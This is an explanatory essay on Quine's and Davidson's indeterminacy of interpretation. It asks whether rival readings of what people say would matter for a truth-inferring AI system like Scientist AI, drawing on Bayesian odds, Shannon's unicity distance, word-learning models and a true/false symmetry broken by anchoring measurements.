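# Does the indeterminacy of interpretation matter in practice for AI systems that infer truth from what people say?

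## What is interpretive indeterminacy, and where would an AI system meet it?

Interpretive indeterminacy is the thesis in the philosophy of language that conflicting interpretations of a speaker can fit everything she says and does. An interpretation, in this sense, assigns meanings to her words and beliefs to her. The American philosopher W. V. Quine and his student Donald Davidson developed the thesis from 1960 onwards, using an imaginary field linguist as their main example.

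The thesis may now apply to engineering. An ordinary language model learns to predict what a person would write. Some researchers want to build a truth-inferring system, which would instead learn to estimate whether claims are true. Most of its training data would be things people have asserted. To get from "somebody asserted x" to a probability that x is true, the system must interpret x. If several interpretations fit all the data, the probability will partly depend on whatever favoured one over the others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation LawZero, have produced a detailed design for such a system, called Scientist AI.

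### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how she tests it. She has already worked out that "Evet" signals assent and "York" dissent. When she points at another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", he says "Evet", and when she asks again in front of an owl, he says "York". After enough trials she can conclude that whatever prompts him to accept "Gavagai" would prompt her to accept "Lo, a rabbit". Quine called this task radical translation, because the linguist starts with no knowledge of what the speaker means or believes.

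Suppose a second linguist suspects that these people think of the world as made of parts rather than whole things. He writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, so every trial that supported his colleague's translation also supports his.

Asking the speakers does not settle which linguist is right. The first linguist can point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, using a local expression that she has translated as "is the same as". Her rival can translate that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a "yes" fits his account as well as hers. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to make this kind of questioning work. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine, arguing that a rival can always adjust the translation of other expressions to compensate,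 however odd the result looks.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The rabbit case supports the inscrutability of reference, the fairly modest conclusion that the evidence does not fix which objects a word picks out. Davidson had a simpler example. If "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, because the two changes cancel out. Quine (1990), in *Pursuit of Truth*, called this indeterminacy trivial and indisputable, and found it ironic that "gavagai" had come to represent a stronger doctrine that it does not illustrate. He said that "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, translates firmly as "Lo, a rabbit". Indeterminacy of reference therefore poses little problem for a system that assigns probabilities to whole sentences.

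A separate claim, about science rather than translation, is that data underdetermine theory, meaning that different theories can agree on every possible observation. Quine borrowed an example from Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from its centre. No measurement can distinguish the two theories, because in the second the measuring rods shrink too.

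The controversial claim is the indeterminacy of translation, which concerns whole sentences. Two translation manuals could each fit all of a people's dispositions to speak and still give incompatible translations of some sentences, as long as differences elsewhere in the language compensate. Quine's main argument for this builds on the underdetermination of theory. Two translators might accept the same physics and agree on how to translate every sentence that reports an observation. If one credits the speakers with that physics and the other credits them with a strange theory that has the same observable consequences, nothing the speakers do will show which translator is right.

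The strong claim, that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, rests on an argument that philosophers dispute and on constructed cases. Quine conceded that he had no real example, because indeterminacy of this kind involves too much of a language and nobody will carry out a radical translation of the same language twice. He pointed to an artificial example by Edwin Levy, built on measurement in deviant geometries. He also mentioned one by G. J. Massey in which a rival translation manual swaps affirmation with denial, "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", so that it conflicts with the ordinary manual on every sentence. Quine thought Massey's example weak, since the translator must treat statements that people volunteer as things they are denying. Robert Kirk objected that the argument from physics either assumes its conclusion or fails to establish it.

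### Missing evidence and missing facts

Noam Chomsky raised the objection that matters most for engineering. In every science, more than one theory fits the data, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat linguistics differently. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between the underdetermination of theories by data and the indeterminacy of translation. Quine argued that even if we settled on one complete theory of nature, which fixed every physical fact, the choice between translation manuals would still be open. Since he recognised no facts about meaning beyond observable behaviour, he concluded that there was nothing left to make one manual right and another wrong.

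Underdetermination means that the available evidence does not settle which hypothesis is right, though there may well be a fact of the matter. Indeterminacy means that rival hypotheses would remain even given all possible evidence, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

Rejecting indeterminacy does not remove the practical problem. Many philosophers do reject it, some because it seems to imply that speakers do not know what they themselves mean. But even if what a speaker means is a definite fact, fixed perhaps by something in her brain, a system trained on text has no access to it. The system's data fit the same rival interpretations as they would if Quine were right, and with the same starting assumptions, a correct calculation gives those rivals the same probabilities in both cases. An engineer therefore has a practical problem either way if a harm estimate swings from low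 to high with the reading of one word. The dispute does affect the choice of remedy, because further measurement might reveal the hidden fact if one exists. If none exists, the designers have to decide what the system should do without a right answer.

### Belief and meaning together, and the whale

Davidson extended the problem from what words mean to what speakers believe. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), he argued that an interpreter can observe that a speaker holds certain sentences true. She holds a sentence true because of what she takes it to mean and what she believes about the world. Davidson called her attitude the "vector of two forces", and the interpreter observes only their combined effect. He could work out the meaning or the belief if he knew the other, but he starts with neither. Davidson proposed starting from the assumption that speakers are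 mostly right and make sense by the interpreter's own standards, a policy known as the principle of charity.

In his example, a ketch sails by and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The companion may have mistaken one kind of sailing boat for another. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word "yawl" a little differently. People reinterpret each other's words in this way all the time without noticing.

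A more everyday case has the same structure. A woman says that a whale is a fish. On one interpretation, call it A, she means by "fish" what a zoologist means, and she is wrong about whales. On interpretation B she uses "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. Then what she said is true, and she may know as much about whales as the zoologist does. The arithmetic of updating on her remark is short:

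odds of A to B after the remark = odds of A to B before it × (chance of the remark under A ÷ chance of the remark under B)

If the remark is equally likely under A and B, the fraction is one and the odds do not change. A listener who thought A three times as likely as B beforehand still thinks so afterwards, and puts the chance that the speaker said something true at one in four. That figure comes entirely from the listener's prior, the probabilities held before the remark. The remark raised the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, at the expense of other possibilities. For a listener who has never heard of whales, the choice between A and B also affects what to conclude about the animals. The speaker's word is some evidence that whales have gills under A, but only that they live in the sea under B.

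Davidson concluded that when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts. Unlike Quine, he did not infer that facts about meaning are missing. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe one temperature in two ways. The choice of scale never affects whether the water is boiling, so the comparison suits "Rome" better than the whale, where A and B disagree about whether the woman said something true.

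A New York court once ruled on a version of the case. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* describes a state law that required inspectors to gauge and brand all fish oil, with a penalty of $25 a barrel for sellers who failed to comply. An inspector demanded his fee for casks of whale oil, and the jury found for him. Scholars still disagree about the verdict. Martí and Ramírez Ludeña (2020), in *On whales and fish. Two models of interpretation*, find two responses plausible. The verdict was arguably incorrect because whales are not fish, as several experts had argued, but it was also arguably correct because a well-established use of "fish" at the time included whales. Phillips, in *Cetacean Semantics*, holds that the dispute concerned only what the legislature meant by "fish oil", much as a court can class tomatoes as vegetables for a tariff without deciding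 any botanical question. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* goes further and claims that whales really were fish until ordinary people changed their minds, for bad reasons. Everyone in this debate shares a language, so the problem is not confined to translating an unfamiliar one. The legislature eventually exempted whale oil from the inspection fees, so the trade no longer needed an answer.

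### How Scientist AI would learn from what people say

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design as requirements, definitions and proofs. It states what the step that converts raw text into training data must achieve, but does not offer a finished algorithm for it.

That conversion comes first, and it turns every source into records of two kinds, which differ visibly in syntax. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date, and does not endorse what was said. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page from 2025 states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because the page does state this, whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. The conversion treats most ordinary sources as communication acts. A factual observation records something the designers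 will vouch for: a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven theorem. These records can serve as anchors, which are statements whose truth is known without relying on anyone's word.

The system is then trained to explain the records. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that would account for them, and the main network, the Predictor, assigns each a probability. Whenever a record reports that someone asserted x, the Explainer must include the truth variable "x is true" among the possible causes. Bengio described the intended result to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast. Even if many people say that the Earth is flat, the system need not raise its probability for a flat Earth, because a better explanation is that these people form a group with false beliefs, for psychological and cultural reasons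 that also explain other things.

All this training aims to make the Predictor's answers match a Bayesian posterior, and the training objective reaches its minimum only when they do. The designers start with a prior over possible causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. Conditioning this prior on the whole dataset gives the posterior. At deployment, the Predictor can also act as a guardrail that blocks outputs whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

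### The step where interpretation enters

Recording a communication act seems to require no theory of meaning, since everyone can agree that the woman uttered the words "a whale is a fish". Bengio and colleagues use this point to answer the worry that their design takes sides on contested questions. They argue that it is a plain fact that someone said "torture is wrong", whatever the status of the moral claim. The conversion still involves a little interpreting, because some program has to decide whether a sentence makes a claim about the world at all. "Red is the best color" has the grammar of a claim, but Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat it as an expression of taste.

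The system takes a larger step when it drops the quotation marks. From the record that she said "a whale is a fish", it forms a variable named by the words *a whale is a fish*, which must be either true or false. The mathematics assumes that each such string describes a determinate property of the world, but the same string is false under interpretation A and true under interpretation B. The system therefore faces Davidson's problem. It learns from the communication acts which sentences people put forward as true, and it must work out what the sentences mean and what the people believe together.

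The design favors interpreting all speakers as using a word in the same sense. The same words name the truth variable and the content of every assertion that uses them, and Bengio and colleagues expect a single shared representation to compress the data best. If most writers use "fish" as zoologists do, it is easiest to assume that the woman does too and conclude that she is mistaken. Interpretation B needs an extra explanatory statement, such as "this speaker calls every sea creature a fish". The Explainer can propose one but is not required to.

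The authors see the gap and expect to close it. They argue that a truth variable with a deviant hidden meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the reports of many speakers, and that it would generally fail somewhere or need a longer description. They then assume that, with enough data and computation, the system will have semantic coverage, meaning that it never confidently excludes the intended reading unless the data warrant doing so. They grant that skill with language does not by itself guarantee that a truth variable has its intended meaning, and they recommend testing the assumption in any system built. They also limit their accuracy guarantees to claims with a determinate truth value.

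Scientist AI's preference for short descriptions resembles an assumption made by the linguist in Quine's example. She translates a word as "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part" because she assumes that the speaker thinks much as she does. Quine remarked that such a linguist "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". In Scientist AI, the prior may well favour the reading that people intend, but where the data fit two readings equally well, the choice between them comes from the prior rather than the evidence.

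### Two views of how much it matters

One view is that indeterminacy rarely matters in practice when data are rich. Quine himself wrote that it is "unlikely to obtrude in practice", because a translator assumes that the speakers think as he does until something shows otherwise, and reads his own categories into their language wherever their behaviour allows. He also wrote that an investigator can, up to a point, tell a misunderstood word from an odd opinion by trying the word in many different sentences and checking whether the odd responses recur with it. A large body of text contains millions of such variations. Dolan (1967), in the early literature on machine translation, argued that Quine's conclusion does not follow because his criteria leave out much of the evidence relevant to judging a translation. The coherence argument of Bengio and colleagues is similar. On this view, the residual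 ambiguity, meaning the probability still spread over rival interpretations once the system has used all its data, should be close to zero for nearly everything people ask.

The opposing view is that the problem returns where answers matter most. Quine found that rival translations agree most closely on sentences about things in plain sight, and he thought translation reasonably determinate only through simple observable generalisations and the basic logical words. Beyond that, there is less evidence to settle what a sentence means. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that there is no ground truth for most of the topics on which people would want predictions, such as what people want, psychology, history and society. For these topics, as for contested claims, there are usually only communication acts, which often contradict one another. New concepts have little past usage to fix their meaning, and when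 people can't check an answer, nobody would notice that the system had answered a different question.

Both views can be correct because they concern averages over different sets of statements. Residual ambiguity could be negligible across a million ordinary statements but large across the few hundred for which someone would build a truth-inferring system.

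## When does more evidence remove a rival interpretation, and when can it not?

More evidence removes a rival interpretation if the speaker would have talked differently had the rival been right. Suppose a listener can question the woman who says that a whale is a fish. On interpretation A she uses "fish" as zoologists do and is wrong about whales, and on interpretation B she uses it for anything that swims in the sea. The listener asks her whether an octopus is a fish. The chance that she says yes might be 80% under B, and perhaps 20% under A because someone who is wrong about whales could be wrong about octopuses too. A yes is then four times as likely under B as under A.

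Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, and does so again for every further answer:

odds of B to A afterwards = odds of B to A beforehand × ratio for answer 1 × ratio for answer 2 × …

Suppose the listener starts at even odds and she says yes to octopuses, squid, shrimp, seals and turtles. If each yes multiplies the odds in favour of B by four, they reach 1,024 to 1. A listener who first thought A three times as likely as B would end at about 341 to 1 for B, so after five answers the starting opinion hardly matters.

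In practice, even if B is right, she will answer no about one time in five, and each no divides the odds by four. A question then yields 1.2 bits of evidence on average (one bit doubles the odds), so the listener needs about 17 questions to reach odds of a million to one. The answers must also be independent. If she once learned from a picture book that all these animals have gills and backbones, a single mistake explains all five answers under A, and together they count for little more than one. Text from the web has the same weakness when many pages copy one source.

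Other questions don't help the listener decide between the two interpretations. She will say yes under both if the listener asks whether cod are fish or whether whales live in the sea. The likelihood ratio for such an answer is one, so even a million of them leave the odds unchanged. The size of a corpus therefore matters less than how many of its sentences would have been different if the rival interpretation were correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, distinguishes radical differences between translations from tiny ones, such as whether two uses of "That is a reindeer" cover exactly the same borderline animals. Evidence against a radical rival turns up constantly, but evidence about the borderline reindeer turns up only when somebody meets one and talks about it.

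### What the prior does when the evidence is neutral

When everything a speaker says is equally likely under two interpretations, only the prior can favor one over the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by the word, or she may be wrong about emeralds.

In Scientist AI, the prior odds come mainly from a preference for short descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, so a rival that takes 20 more bits to describe starts at odds of 1 to 2²⁰, or about one to a million. Ten answers that each favoured the rival by four to one would make the odds even. Evidence that distinguishes the readings can therefore quickly outweigh a simplicity prior, but if the evidence is neutral, the odds stay where the prior set them.

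The figure of 20 bits depends on the language in which the designers write their descriptions. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain date and blue after it, and "bleen" for the reverse. In English, "grue" needs a longer description than "green" because its definition has to mention the date. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", green needs the longer definition. If a change of language alters the difference in length between two descriptions by c bits, it alters the prior odds by a factor of 2ᶜ. If the odds start at one in a million, a 10-bit change in favour of the less likely interpretation raises them to about one in a thousand, a 20-bit change makes them about even, and a 30-bit change makes that interpretation about a thousand times likelier than its rival.

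The choice of description language can shift the odds between two interpretations only by a fixed factor, because a program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another. In cases like the whale, where evidence accumulates, enough of it will outweigh that factor. When two interpretations tie, no evidence accumulates to outweigh it, so the designers in effect decided between them when they chose the language. They could defend that choice if some properties were objectively more natural than others, as the American philosopher David Lewis came to believe.

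### Why a large puzzle usually has one solution

Optimists reply that two interpretations will hardly ever fit equally well when the body of evidence is as large as human speech. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a crossword that has two different solutions. *On the nature of purpose*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about his letters with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, quotes Dennett on the "great pains" needed to compose such a puzzle. Dennett then asked Rosenberg to imagine doing the same for everything people have ever said, in all languages, and producing two equally good versions of Google Translate that disagreed.

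Dennett called the general rule the cryptographer's maxim: if you have found one solution to a puzzle, you have found the only one. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013) collects passages from his book in which he applies the maxim to people. An interpretation of a person has to fit their complicated brain, their body's deep involvement with the world, and their evolutionary and personal history. Dennett concluded that the indeterminacy of radical translation is "truly negligible in practice". He allowed that two interpretations could survive every test, in which case no deeper fact would make one of them right, but he thought the many constraints made a unique interpretation immensely probable. When a tie threatens, he wrote, what breaks it is always more facts about behaviour, "more of the same". If he is right, the builders of a system that infers truth from what people say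 mostly need more data.

In *Communication theory of secrecy systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already worked out how much data a code-breaker needs. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and specifying one picked at random takes 88.4 bits, which Shannon called the entropy of the key.

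The code-breaker's help comes from the redundancy of English. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information. A letter in an English text carries only about 1.5, because its neighbours make it partly predictable, as a "q" does for the "u" that follows. The difference, 3.2 bits, is roughly what each letter of the coded message reveals about the key. Dividing one number by the other gives the unicity distance, the length at which the code-breaker can expect a single solution:

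unicity distance = entropy of the key ÷ redundancy per letter = 88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

This is because a wrong key nearly always produces gibberish. After N letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce passable English is roughly 2^(88.4 − 3.2N). At ten letters this is about 10¹⁷, though many of those keys differ only in letters that the message does not use. At 28 letters it falls below one, and at 40 it is about a trillionth.

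John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied this mathematics to a claim by the philosopher John Searle that one could just as well interpret the symbols of a Chinese conversation as chess moves or stock-market predictions. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) imagines someone who takes the character for "dog" to mean IBM. To read the first sentence as a stock-market prediction, this person must find suitable meanings for its other characters. When "dog" comes up again, it must still mean IBM, and the first sentence has already restricted what the characters around it can mean, so the scheme soon fails. McCarthy put the limit for English ciphers at about 20 letters. He assumed that English carries one bit per letter, which would lower Shannon's ratio to 24.

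An interpreter can always save the stock-market reading by adding special rules, but the rules grow with the conversation. McCarthy thought that a full statement of them would almost certainly be as long as the text itself. This growth also answers the worry about description languages, at least for rivals of this type. Changing the language shifts the odds by a fixed factor, while a rival that needs even one extra bit per sentence is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely after a thousand sentences.

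In the same draft, McCarthy conceded that Searle, given a chapter of a Chinese novel and a dictionary, could probably find a few rare words whose meanings he could change without spoiling the sense. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) had supplied two cryptograms with two solutions each, and left the second solutions as a puzzle. One cryptogram decodes to "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). A second solution is to read "fort" for "mort", which makes the prisoner strong. The letter "m" occurs only once in the sentence and "f" not at all, so the rest of the message can't settle which is right. The message has 30 letters, slightly more than the unicity distance, yet a code-breaker could work out every other letter and still not know whether the prisoner was alive.

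So the maxim is convincing about interpretations as a whole but much less so about a single word that people seldom use. The comparison with ciphers also makes interpretation look easier than it is. Shannon's code-breaker already knows what English looks like and only has to find the key. An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and so has less idea of what a sensible message would be. Some people also deliberately write messages with two solutions. People who use political dog whistles, for example, often want both readings, and a commenter on *On the nature of purpose* mentions that the context itself can support both even though they exclude each other.

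### Constraints that an interpreter might have missed

Gareth Evans thought Quine's linguists had given up too early. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), he looked at how words combine. A linguist could show the speakers a brown rabbit with one white foot and ask whether it is a white gavagai. If "gavagai" means an undetached rabbit part, they should say yes, since the white foot is such a part. If they say no, that counts against the rabbit-part translation. Its defender can translate "white" as "part of a white animal", but the speakers also call clouds and huts white, so the translation needs another adjustment for those cases. Quine's defenders are probably right that some adjustment is always available, but each one lengthens the description of the translation. The rivals that avoid this are those that reinterpret the whole vocabulary by a single rule, such as Davidson's shift of every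 place by 100 miles.

Lewis (1974) made the more general reply in *Radical Interpretation*, which imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The solution has to satisfy six principles. Among other things, it should credit Karl with beliefs that someone with his evidence and training would form, give him good reasons for what he does, treat him as trying to speak truthfully, and assign meanings to his sentences by reasonably simple rules. Lewis refused to accept that two very different solutions could satisfy all the principles perfectly, calling this "the place to hold the line". He said that anyone who proved it possible would only have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

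He labelled that sentence "Credo", and it is a statement of faith. That faith was reasonable, since nobody had shown him a convincing example, but a system's designers cannot program a constraint that nobody has found yet. Lewis was also asking whether the physical facts settle what Karl means, not whether an investigator could discover it, and he noted that a real investigator never has all of those facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute even the idealised claim that an interpreter who knew every physical truth could work out the rest.

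Lewis suspected that Davidson's version of the problem, in which the interpreter's only evidence is the sentences that Karl accepts, might be "severely indeterminate if taken by itself", even if the full problem has a fairly definite solution. This smaller problem leaves out Karl's behaviour apart from speech, and speech as a social practice. A system that learns mainly from communication acts is closer to Davidson's interpreter than to Lewis's, because it has an enormous record of what people said and a much thinner one of what they were doing at the time.

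Two kinds of indeterminacy seemed undeniable to Lewis. One concerns only how sentences are parsed and what single words refer to. The other arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and there are several ways to compromise. In the whale example, interpretation A gives the woman a false belief and B gives her an unusual word. Quine saw no systematic way to choose between such compromises. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he asked how much "grotesqueness" in people's beliefs an interpreter should accept to avoid a given amount in their grammar. Bostrom answers that psychology supplies the standard, because some combinations of belief and usage are more plausible in real people than others. He expects the remaining indeterminacy to be slight. A Bayesian system's prior has to represent that psychology as penalties, measured in bits, for odd beliefs and odd words. If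 the relative sizes of those penalties are wrong and the evidence is thin, the system will pick the wrong compromise with great confidence.

### Learning a word that could mean infinitely many things

Psychologists often cite Quine for the idea that any new word could have infinitely many meanings, including silly ones such as "a spark plug or an elephant". Many concluded that children must have strong built-in rules that exclude nearly all of them. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, showed mathematically that much weaker rules would be enough.

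Their ideal learner hears a word many times. On each occasion a set of possible meanings comes to mind, and the learner crosses off any earlier candidate that is missing from the new set. She has learned the word when only one candidate remains. Blythe and colleagues assumed at first that the true meaning comes to mind every time, and that every false meaning has some chance of not doing so. They then put the false meanings in order and wrote p₁(t), p₂(t) and so on for the chance that each is still a candidate after t uses of the word, given that the ones before it have gone. The chance that the learner knows the word by then is

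L(t) = (1 − p₁(t)) × (1 − p₂(t)) × (1 − p₃(t)) × …

She can learn the word in a finite time exactly when the sum p₁(t) + p₂(t) + p₃(t) + … shrinks to zero as t grows. If there are finitely many false meanings, the sum always shrinks to zero. If there are infinitely many, each term can shrink to zero while the sum does not, so she can learn the word only if the false meanings become less plausible fast enough further down the list.

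Plausibility can fall off very slowly and still count as falling "fast enough". In one simulation, the most tempting false meaning came to mind on 99% of occasions, and the ten-millionth still did on about 84%. Of nearly 17 million candidates, about 14 million occurred to the learner at each use. She could still learn the word in about the time it took to rule out the most tempting one alone. The number of uses this takes is approximately ln ε ÷ ln c, where c is how often that meaning comes to mind and ε is the share of learners who have not yet learned the word. With c at 0.99, all but one learner in a thousand will know the word after about 690 uses. If plausibility falls off only logarithmically, the learner can fail in principle, but in the example that Blythe and colleagues calculated, this became a problem only beyond about 10¹⁸ candidates.

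The first assumption is unnecessary. In further simulations with 100 candidates, learners who tracked how often each meaning came to mind found the true one even if it occurred to them less than half the time, though they took longer. The true meaning had to come to mind more often than any false one. Blythe and colleagues suggest that ordinary words meet this condition because languages adapt to the people who learn them, and a word whose meaning nobody could guess would soon change its meaning. But if a false meaning came to mind most often, the same method would lead the learner to it, and more examples would only reinforce the error.

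The second assumption is necessary because a false meaning that comes to mind on every occasion can never be ruled out. In the formula, raising c from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the number of uses needed from 690 to about 69,000, and if c is exactly one, no number is enough. McCarthy gives the example of a parent who points at a dog and says "doggie". The child can work out that the word does not mean the finger, because sooner or later someone will say it without pointing. But every dog has undetached parts, so hearing the word more often cannot rule out "undetached dog parts" as its meaning. The learner can prefer "dog" only because it is the more plausible meaning to begin with.

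### Symmetries that no amount of text can break

The unicity distance has a similar exception. Suppose a source sends only the letters X and O. The first letter is a coin toss, and each later letter repeats the one before it nine times out of ten. A cipher either swaps the two letters or leaves them alone. A code-breaker can never find the key, because swapping X and O turns every message into an equally likely one. Longer messages don't help when the symmetry is exact. Shannon's formula still gives a unicity distance of about two letters, since the key is one bit and the source has about 0.53 bits of redundancy per letter, but the formula assumes that a wrong key produces something close to random letters. McCarthy told Dennett that double interpretations were rare because they arise only where a problem has some symmetry. That is a good reason to look for symmetries in the problem that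 a truth-inferring system has to solve.

It has an obvious one, between true and false. Suppose the system describes each source by its accuracy p, the chance that what it says about a yes-or-no claim matches the truth. A source with accuracy 0.9 says yes to some claim. If the claim is true, the chance of that yes was 0.9. Now suppose instead that the claim is false and the source's accuracy is 0.1. Such a source gets nine claims in ten wrong, so the chance that it would say yes to a false claim is also 0.9. The same goes for every answer from every source:

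chance of all the answers, given the truth values and accuracies p = chance of all the answers, given the opposite truth values and accuracies 1 − p

The likelihood ratio between the two interpretations is exactly one, however many answers the system collects. Comparing sources does not help either. Two independent sources with accuracy 0.9 agree on 82% of claims, because they are both right about 81% and both wrong about 1%, and so do two independent sources with accuracy 0.1, because they are both right about 1% and both wrong about 81%. A system that began with no preference between accurate and inaccurate sources would therefore always give every claim a probability of one half. In practice, the system avoids this by starting with a prior that people are right more often than wrong, which is a version of Davidson's principle of charity.

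A translation program can still be useful with this kind of flip. Bostrom imagines one that translates German into English perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. He says its inventor would become a millionaire, since customers could delete the prefix. Customers could do this because they would notice the prefix. But a guardrail with an undetected flip would block harmless outputs and let harmful ones through.

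The flip is harder to carry out when sentences are logically connected. Suppose it is raining but not cold, so "it is raining and it is cold" is false. Reversing every truth value makes "it is raining" false, "it is cold" true, and the combined sentence true. But a sentence joined by "and" can't be true when one part is false, unless "and" now means "or". The rival manual that Quine credited to Massey therefore has to swap "and" with "or" as well as affirmation with denial. A system that keeps the ordinary meaning of "and" fixed would run into contradictions under the flip, provided that its sources make enough logically connected claims and the system checks the connections.

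### How anchors break the tie

Anchors remove a rival interpretation more directly. Suppose the system knows from measurements whether three claims are true, and a source got all three right. A source with accuracy 0.9 would do so with a chance of 0.9³, or 72.9%, and a source with accuracy 0.1 with a chance of 0.1³, or 0.1%. The result therefore favours the accurate source by 729 to 1. No amount of unverified text could do this, because without measurements the flip can reverse every truth value.

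The benefit extends to sources that nobody has checked. If a second source agrees with the first on most of the claims they both discuss, it must be mostly accurate too, and the same reasoning then applies to a third. A few anchors could therefore settle the direction of truth for a large network of sources, and Scientist AI has many anchors among its factual observations.

This all assumes that sources are about as accurate on unverified claims as on verified ones. A community might be right about tides and boiling points but mostly wrong about a contested question that no instrument can settle. If the system gives each subject its own accuracy and assumes no link between them, the flip returns in full for the contested subject, and anchors on other subjects don't help. If it assumes a link, the strength of that link limits what it can learn from those anchors. For example, suppose the designers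 allow a 1% chance that sources who are reliable on checkable matters are reliably wrong on the contested one. Both possibilities predict the same answers about tides, so the odds between them would stay at 99 to 1 even after a billion more verified answers about tides, and only an anchor on the contested subject could change them.

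## Which rival interpretations would change an answer?

A rival interpretation matters to a user only if it would change the answer to something she asks. Some rivals never would, because they attach different things to the words but leave every sentence as true or false as it was. They only redescribe what the speaker said. Others change whether some sentence is true, as when the woman's "fish" turns out to cover whales. Evidence may fail to rule out either type, but failing to rule out a redescription does no harm.

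### Relabelling everything at once

A small language might have names for three animals (Tabitha the cat, Rex the dog and Polly the parrot) and two predicates, "is black" and "fears". Only Tabitha and Rex are black, and the only fear among the three is Tabitha's fear of Rex. A rival interpretation replaces Tabitha with Rex, Rex with Polly and Polly with Tabitha, both in what the names refer to and in what the predicates are true of.

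| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha" | Tabitha | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Tabitha |
| "is black" | true of Tabitha and Rex | true of Rex and Polly |
| "fears" | holds from Tabitha to Rex | holds from Rex to Polly |

On the shifted interpretation, "Tabitha is black" is about Rex, one of the two animals "is black" now applies to, so the sentence is still true. "Polly is black" is about Tabitha, whom the predicate no longer applies to, so it is still false. "Tabitha fears Rex" is about Rex and Polly, in that order, and is still true. The language has twelve simple sentences, three with "is black" and nine with "fears", and all twelve keep their truth values because the same rule shifts both the names and the predicates.

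Longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" also have the same truth value on both interpretations, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Everything is black" is false on both because one animal is an exception, Polly on one interpretation and Tabitha on the other.

The same relabelling works for any number of objects. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine calls the relabelling rule a proxy function, and suggests that "Tabitha" could even refer to the whole cosmos minus the cat. People would go on saying the same sentences in the same circumstances. Davidson accepted this because he thought the function of reference is "exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences", meaning the circumstances in which each sentence would be true (quoted in Williams 2012, *Davidson on reference*). Gamester and Williams, in *Radical parochialism about reference*, discuss an argument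 that there is no fact of the matter about what ordinary words refer to. Even if that argument succeeds, someone who asks whether Tabitha is black still gets the right answer.

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits this case well, because a fixed rule converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Bostrom draws the natural conclusion about proxy functions, that two theories with the same structure are not really different if a simple rule translates one into the other.

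Relabelling is harmless only if the system does it everywhere. Forty degrees is a hot day in Celsius but close to freezing in Fahrenheit, so a reader who combines the number from one scale with the unit of the other makes a bad mistake. Likewise, a system that kept the ordinary names but used the shifted "is black" would conclude that Polly is black and Tabitha is not.

### When a redescription leaks into the answers

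"Everywhere" has to include situations that never happen. Suppose a user asks whether Polly would be black if someone dyed her feathers black. On the ordinary interpretation, the answer is yes. But if the shifted "is black" means "is Rex or Polly", as the table might suggest, then "Polly is black" is about Tabitha and would still be false after the dyeing. To give the same answer as the ordinary interpretation, the shifted "is black" has to cover whichever animals replace black ones. If Polly were black, it would then cover Tabitha, who replaces her, and the answer would be yes on both interpretations.

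An interpretation can therefore get every actual truth value right and still give wrong answers to "what if" questions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is correct that "snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is in fact white and grass is in fact green. In a drought, the grass would turn brown but "snow is white" would still be true. Davidson saw no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than Sydney. Williams (2008), in *Permutations and foster problems*, doubts that Davidson could hold this view and still rule out mismatches like the one between snow and grass, because the principle he needs to defend it would also readmit them.

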